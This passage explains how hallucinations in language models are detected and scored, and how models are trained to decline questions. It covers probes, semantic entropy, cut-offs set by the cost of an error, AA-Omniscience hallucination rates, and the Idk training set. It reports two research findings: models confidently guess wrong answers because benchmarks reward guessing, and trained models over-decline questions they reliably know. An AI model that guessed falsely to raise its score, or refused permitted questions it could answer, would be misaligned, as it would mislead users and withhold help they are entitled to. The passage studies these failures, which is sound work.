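No type of access to the model guaranteed a better detector. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.665 for methods that use token probabilities, 0.661 for text-only methods and 0.659 for methods that use hidden states. The best hidden-state methods did much better than these averages, especially on tool calls, where the accuracy probe scored between 0.86 and 0.93, but other hidden-state methods were close to chance. All the methods did poorly on summaries.

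A test can also differ from the training data in language. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compared English with German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Models answer much less accurately in languages with little training text, and the researchers tested whether detectors get worse at the same rate. Their main detector was a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations at the first token of the answer.

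The table shows the average change relative to English on questions about capitals of places, many of them obscure. The last two rows come from a version of the detector that reads attention outputs instead:

| | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | −17% | −58% | −64% | −66% |
| AUROC, trained in the same language | −5% | −10% | −6% | −11% |
| AUROC, trained only in English | −22% | −32% | −30% | −35% |
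| AUROC, trained in all five languages | −8% | −13% | −9% | −14% |

The detectors' AUROC fell by a much smaller percentage than the models' accuracy, but this exaggerates the difference because accuracy can fall to 0, while a detector that guesses at random still has an AUROC of 0.5. An 11% fall from the English average AUROC of 0.79 gives about 0.70, which removes nearly a third of the detector's advantage over chance.

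A probe trained only on English did barely better than chance in Urdu, with an AUROC of about 0.52. Adding training examples from the other languages recovered most of the loss, so a developer using a probe in Bengali needs some graded Bengali answers. Semantic entropy needs no graded answers, but it did worse than the probes in every language. It grouped answers by the similarity of their multilingual embeddings rather than by entailment, so an entailment model that works well in these languages might improve it.

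### Combining entropy with a correctness probe

The ranking changes with the model and the task, so a developer might do better to use more than one signal. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, divide the methods into two families. Entropy-based methods, such as semantic entropy, its probes and the likelihood of the answer, treat a concentrated distribution as a sign of confidence. Correctness-based methods learn from graded answers. They represent this second family with a logistic regression on the hidden state of the prompt, which is again a lightweight stand-in for P(IK).

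On trivia, the better family depended on the model:

| Model | Correctness probe, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Rank correlation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Xiong and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the two kinds of score are only moderately correlated. Since both predict errors, they must differ partly in which errors they detect or which mistakes they make. With Qwen, many questions had a semantic entropy of 0, including some with right answers and some with repeated wrong ones. The probe gave these questions a range of scores, often with a higher risk for the wrong answers.

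Phillips and colleagues used a second logistic regression to combine the entropy score with the probe's score. On average over the four models, this improved AUROC for every entropy-based method on trivia, biomedical questions and a harder set of medical questions. The combination also beat the probe alone in most cases.

They also measured what happens when a system declines the riskiest questions, because a method with a good AUROC can still do badly at this. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. Sixty of the right answers and ten of the wrong ones have a semantic entropy of 0, and all the others have an entropy of 0.8. The AUROC is 0.76. But even the strictest cut-off lets through all 70 answers with an entropy of 0, and 14% of those are wrong. To keep its error rate below 5% with this score, a system would have to decline every question. If a probe ranked those 70 answers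 and put only one wrong one in the top half, answering just those 35 questions would bring the error rate down to 3%.

Ministral 8B showed this pattern on biomedical questions. Entropy-based methods could not get the error rate to 15% or below while still answering a meaningful share of the questions, whereas methods that included the probe could. To measure how well a system keeps to a chosen limit, the researchers set a cut-off on one group of questions and checked the error rate on another. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ the rate on the new questions, the target calibration error is

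$$TCE = \text{average of } |R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha| \text{ over targets from 5\% to 30\%}$$

A system with a target of 10% wrong answers that gives 18% adds 0.08 to this average. The combined scores lowered the average in most cases. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on the hard medical questions, where the probe didn't reliably help. The researchers attribute this to the models' low accuracy on that set, which made the probe harder to calibrate.

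The reported gains may be slightly too high, because the combining step was trained on the same examples as the probe. The combination also needs graded answers, as the probe does, and the study didn't test it on a subject or language that the probe had never seen. According to the paper's conclusion, the gains require no extra runs of the model, but that is true only when the entropy signal comes from a probe or from the probability of one answer. Combining the probe with semantic entropy itself still requires all the sampling.

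### What each method needs and misses

The open models in these comparisons have at most 70 billion parameters, and the closed ones are GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so the rankings may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Larger size seems to favour P(True) over semantic entropy. P(True) improved with model size in tests from 2022 and 2024, and Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors make up a larger share of a larger model's mistakes. Pawar and colleagues found that semantic entropy was no better than chance for GPT-5.4 on financial summaries, which fits that trend, but their grouping step was also most likely to fail on that task.

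For the models that researchers have compared directly, the choice depends mostly on what access a developer has, how long the answers are and whether graded examples exist:

| Method | Needs | Cost for a new question | Detects best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) and accuracy probes | Hidden states and graded answers | One pass over the question or answer | Errors on familiar kinds of question, including some repeated ones | Errors on new subjects or in new languages |
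| P(True) | Token probabilities, and graded examples for good calibration | One short extra run, or more if the prompt lists sampled answers | Errors that a chat model can recognise on review, including in mathematics | Errors that the model also accepts on review |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated sampling and a judge of entailment | About ten extra answers and 18 to 90 entailment checks | Sentence-length answers that change between samples | Repeated errors, and errors in long worked solutions |
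| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states, and semantic entropy scores for training | One pass over the question or answer | Questions on which the model's answers would vary | Repeated errors, and some varying ones on new tasks |
| Probability of one answer | Token probabilities | Almost nothing | Errors in answers of a few words | Confident errors, and errors in longer text |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | A few extra tokens | Multiple-choice errors by chat models | Errors stated with high confidence |
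| Entropy score plus accuracy probe | Everything that both parts need | The cost of both parts | Varying errors and some repeated ones | Errors that neither part detects |

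## From a score to a decision to answer or decline

A developer who has a score for each question still has to choose a cut-off below which the system declines. The right cut-off depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and declining earns 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is more than 0 when

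$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer, $L$ | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

The cut-off of 0.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used to classify a question as known therefore corresponds to $L = 1$, where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. That might suit a trivia game, but a tool that gives drug doses needs a much higher cut-off.

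Declining may also score something other than 0. If the system can search for a source or pass the question to a person, and this earns $d$ points on average, answering is better only when $p$ is above $(L+d)/(1+L)$. With $L = 1$, a fallback that earns 0.5 points raises the cut-off from 50% to 75%. If each refusal instead loses 0.2 points because users dislike it, the cut-off falls to 40%.

### Turning a score into a probability

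The rule compares $p$ with a fixed number, so it works only if $p$ is calibrated. Suppose a chat model's P(True) is 0.9 for a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. With $L = 3$, the system answers because 0.9 is above 0.75, and the developer expects to earn 0.6 points per question. The actual average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points.

Semantic entropy can't go into the formula at all, because it is measured in nats and isn't a probability. A developer first has to grade some answers and work out how often the model is right at each level of entropy. Suppose 200 graded questions give this result:

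| Semantic entropy | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| above 0, up to 0.80 | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| above 0.80 | 60 | 15 | 25% |

With $L = 1$, the system should answer the questions in the top two rows. It gets 116 right and 24 wrong, which earns 92 points, compared with 62 for answering everything. With $L = 3$, it should answer only the 90 questions with an entropy of 0, which earns 54 points. Adding the middle row lowers the total to 44, and answering everything loses 76 points.

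Semantic entropy can rank questions without graded answers, but a developer needs them to set a cut-off. The graded questions also have to resemble the ones that users will ask. If the developer in this example moves the system to a subject full of popular misconceptions, the model might be right on only 60% of the questions where all its samples agree, even though the entropies would look the same as before. With $L = 3$, another 90 such questions would bring 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, turning a gain of 54 points into a loss of 54.

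The form of the question can cause the same failure. The entropy of a set of yes-or-no answers can't exceed 0.69, so a cut-off of 0.80 chosen on open questions would let the model answer every yes-or-no question, including those on which its answers split evenly. Trained predictors have a similar weakness. The trivia probe's cut-off gave poor results on city questions.

### Accuracy after declining

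Farquhar and colleagues use rejection accuracy to measure what a system gains by declining to answer. Rejection accuracy at 80%, for example, is the accuracy when the system answers only the 80% of questions with the highest confidence scores. If the scores are useful, accuracy should rise as the system declines more questions. The area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) summarises accuracy across all cut-offs.

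Suppose a model answers five questions, and a detector ranks the answers from most to least confident as right, right, wrong, right, wrong:

| Questions answered | Rejection accuracy | Points if $L = 1$ | Points if $L = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 67% | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 60% | 1 | −3 |

The AURAC is 0.80, the average of the five accuracies. The AUROC is 0.83, because the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

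Now suppose a weaker model's answers are right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. The AUROC is again 0.83, but the AURAC is only 0.61. The detector ranks the answers equally well in both cases, but the user of the weaker model gets more wrong answers. AURAC is closer to what a user experiences because it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the detector's ranking, while AUROC depends only on the ranking.

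That makes AURAC a poor way to compare detectors across models. For the stronger model in this example, a detector that ranked at random would average 0.60 and a perfect one would reach only 0.87. For the weaker model, the corresponding scores are 0.40 and 0.71. The prediction rejection ratio in the LM-Polygraph tests corrects for this by dividing a detector's improvement over random ranking by the improvement a perfect detector would achieve.

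AURAC also averages over cut-offs that nobody would choose. In the biography test, semantic entropy had the higher AURAC even though P(True) was slightly more accurate at the stricter cut-offs. A developer who knows $L$ can instead compare each method's points at its best cut-off, as in the table above.

### Why models guess

Most tests of language models measure the share of right answers and treat a refusal the same as a mistake. This is the case $L = 0$, where the cut-off is 0 and guessing never lowers the score. On 1,000 questions, each of which a model has a 10% chance of getting right, it scores about 100 points by guessing and none by declining, but guessing also produces about 900 false statements.

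In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions, and argue that training and evaluation reward guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) says that major benchmarks reward it too, and that the incentive also applies to the companies that train the models. It limits this criticism to factual questions. In coding, an attempt that might fail can still be useful because someone can run the program to check it.

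On this view, a model gives wrong answers partly because training has encouraged it to guess, so it could guess less without learning anything new. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the work of Kalai and colleagues, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

### How often current models guess

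Artificial Analysis's benchmark AA-Omniscience penalises guessing on difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Right answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and refusals leave it unchanged, so $L = 1$. The score runs from −100 to 100, and only four of the 40 models in the first results scored above 0, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

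The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

In November 2025 the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 88%. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was therefore much more likely than Claude Opus 4.7 to guess when it did not know the answer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92%. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the change was mostly in how readily the model guessed.

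These are the most recent figures:

| Model | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

The two Gemini rates are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the other two are from the firm's posts on those models. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have started guessing more.

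A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model estimates its chance of success poorly. For example, a model could estimate that chance exactly on each of 100 questions. The chance is 90% on 60 of them, 60% on 20 and 10% on the other 20. With $L = 1$, the model should answer the first 80. On average it gets 66 right and 14 wrong and declines 20, so its hallucination rate is 14/34, or 41%. If it also declined the 60% questions, its rate would fall to 13%, but its net score would fall from 52 to 48.

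A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either. A model that could answer 60% of the questions correctly but declined 90 out of 100 at random would get six right and four wrong. Its rate would be 4/94, about 4%, the same as Gemini 4 Argon's.

Accuracy helps to tell these cases apart. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so about 93% of its answers were right. If it had declined questions at random, it could have answered about 93% of the whole set correctly, but the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark is 68%. Carbon must therefore have been good at choosing which questions to decline. The same calculation for Claude Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, gives about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but only 79% of its answers were right.

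Good choices could still come from general signs of difficulty, such as an obscure name in the question, rather than from anything specific to what Carbon knows. The benchmark's published rates can't distinguish the two. Distinguishing them would take the kind of test described earlier, on questions where two models differ.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Whether a model should answer or decline depends on the scoring rule, and one benchmark can be scored by two rules. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the firm's overall index and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If the index simply adds the two weighted parts, they contribute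 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 points out of a possible 15.

If the model attempts one of the declined questions and gets it right, its accuracy rises by one point, but its rate also rises, to 20/39 or 51%, because one fewer question counts as not correct. The index gains about 0.04 points. If the attempt is wrong, the rate becomes 21/40 and the index loses about 0.13. An attempt therefore raises the expected index only if the chance of success is above 78%, whereas it raises the benchmark's own expected net score at anything above 50%. A model that is 65% sure of an answer should give it to maximise the net score but decline to maximise the index.

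An open rubric avoids this ambiguity by stating the penalty in the prompt. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 3 and "I don't know" score 0. The model can then calculate that it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and a grader can treat a refusal at 65% confidence as correct.

A tester can also ask the same questions with penalties of 1, 3 and 9. A model that uses its confidence well should decline more as the penalty rises, and at each penalty its least certain answers should still be right more often than the break-even rate. If the number of refusals hardly changes, the model is following a fixed habit. An open rubric can't make the model's confidence accurate, though. A model that is 95% sure of most of its wrong answers will give them under all three penalties. Ordinary users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so the developer still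 has to choose a default penalty.

### Training a model to decline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models have more information about what they don't know than they use, since entropy computed from outside the model can predict many of their errors. One response is to train a model to act on that information. For this purpose, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, 2024) built a training set called Idk, for "I don't know", from 87,622 trivia questions.

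Llama 2 7B Chat answered each question ten times. If all ten answers were right, the question counted as known, and the training example used one of those answers. Otherwise the example used a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. This standard is very strict, because a model that gets a question right 90% of the time will produce ten right answers in a row only about 35% of the time, so most such questions would count as unknown.

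Cheng and colleagues compared several ways to use the examples. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies, favouring a right answer over a refusal for known questions and a refusal over a wrong answer for unknown ones. "Best of ten" samples ten replies and keeps the one that a separately trained scoring model rates highest. A fourth method combines training sets made with different standards for "known" and adds a confidence level to each prompt, so users can adjust the model's caution without retraining it. This resembles an open rubric, except that the user sets the level of caution directly instead of stating a penalty.

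Their main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines when they count as unknown. The last row of the table follows from the share of unknown questions in each set and isn't one of their methods.

| Method | Answered correctly, trivia | Truthful rate, trivia | Truthful rate, Google questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking the model to say "I don't know" | 37.4% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
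| Supervised training | 28.6% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Confidence level in the prompt | 27.4% | 75.9% | 72.3% |
| Declining every question | 0% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

Training clearly helped on trivia. On questions that people had typed into Google, which were not in the training data, a system that refused everything would have beaten every method. The truthful rate gives full credit for declining any question the model doesn't always get right, so it favours caution, especially on hard question sets. A stricter standard for "known" puts more questions in the group where refusals earn credit, so the finding that it makes a model more truthful is partly a result of how the rate is calculated.

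The drawback of this caution is clearest with supervised training. The model gave wrong answers to only 6% of the trivia questions, and 83% of the answers it gave were right. But it also declined 43% of the questions that it had answered correctly in all ten attempts. DPO recovered many of those answers. Using a larger model also helped. After supervised training, Llama 2 70B Chat had a truthful rate of 80.6% and answered 57.8% of the questions correctly.

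Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on labels made from other models' answers. Its truthful rate was 74.8% with its own labels, 69.0% with Mistral's and 61.9% with Baichuan's. They conclude that the training set has to match the model, which is probably right. But the other models' sets also contained more "I don't know" examples, which alone make a model decline more, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the mismatch in knowledge.

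Later training methods, such as the reinforcement learning of Yang and colleagues, have reduced the damage. Yang and colleagues give a reward of +1 for a right decision to answer or decline and −1 for a wrong one, which amounts to a cut-off at a 50% chance that the model could solve the problem. A developer can change the cut-off by changing the rewards.

All of these methods still have trouble with errors that the model makes as confidently as it states facts. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to decline, and it refused questions that led to such errors about as rarely as questions it had been answering correctly. Training the model to decline more often would therefore probably remove correct answers at about the same rate as these errors.
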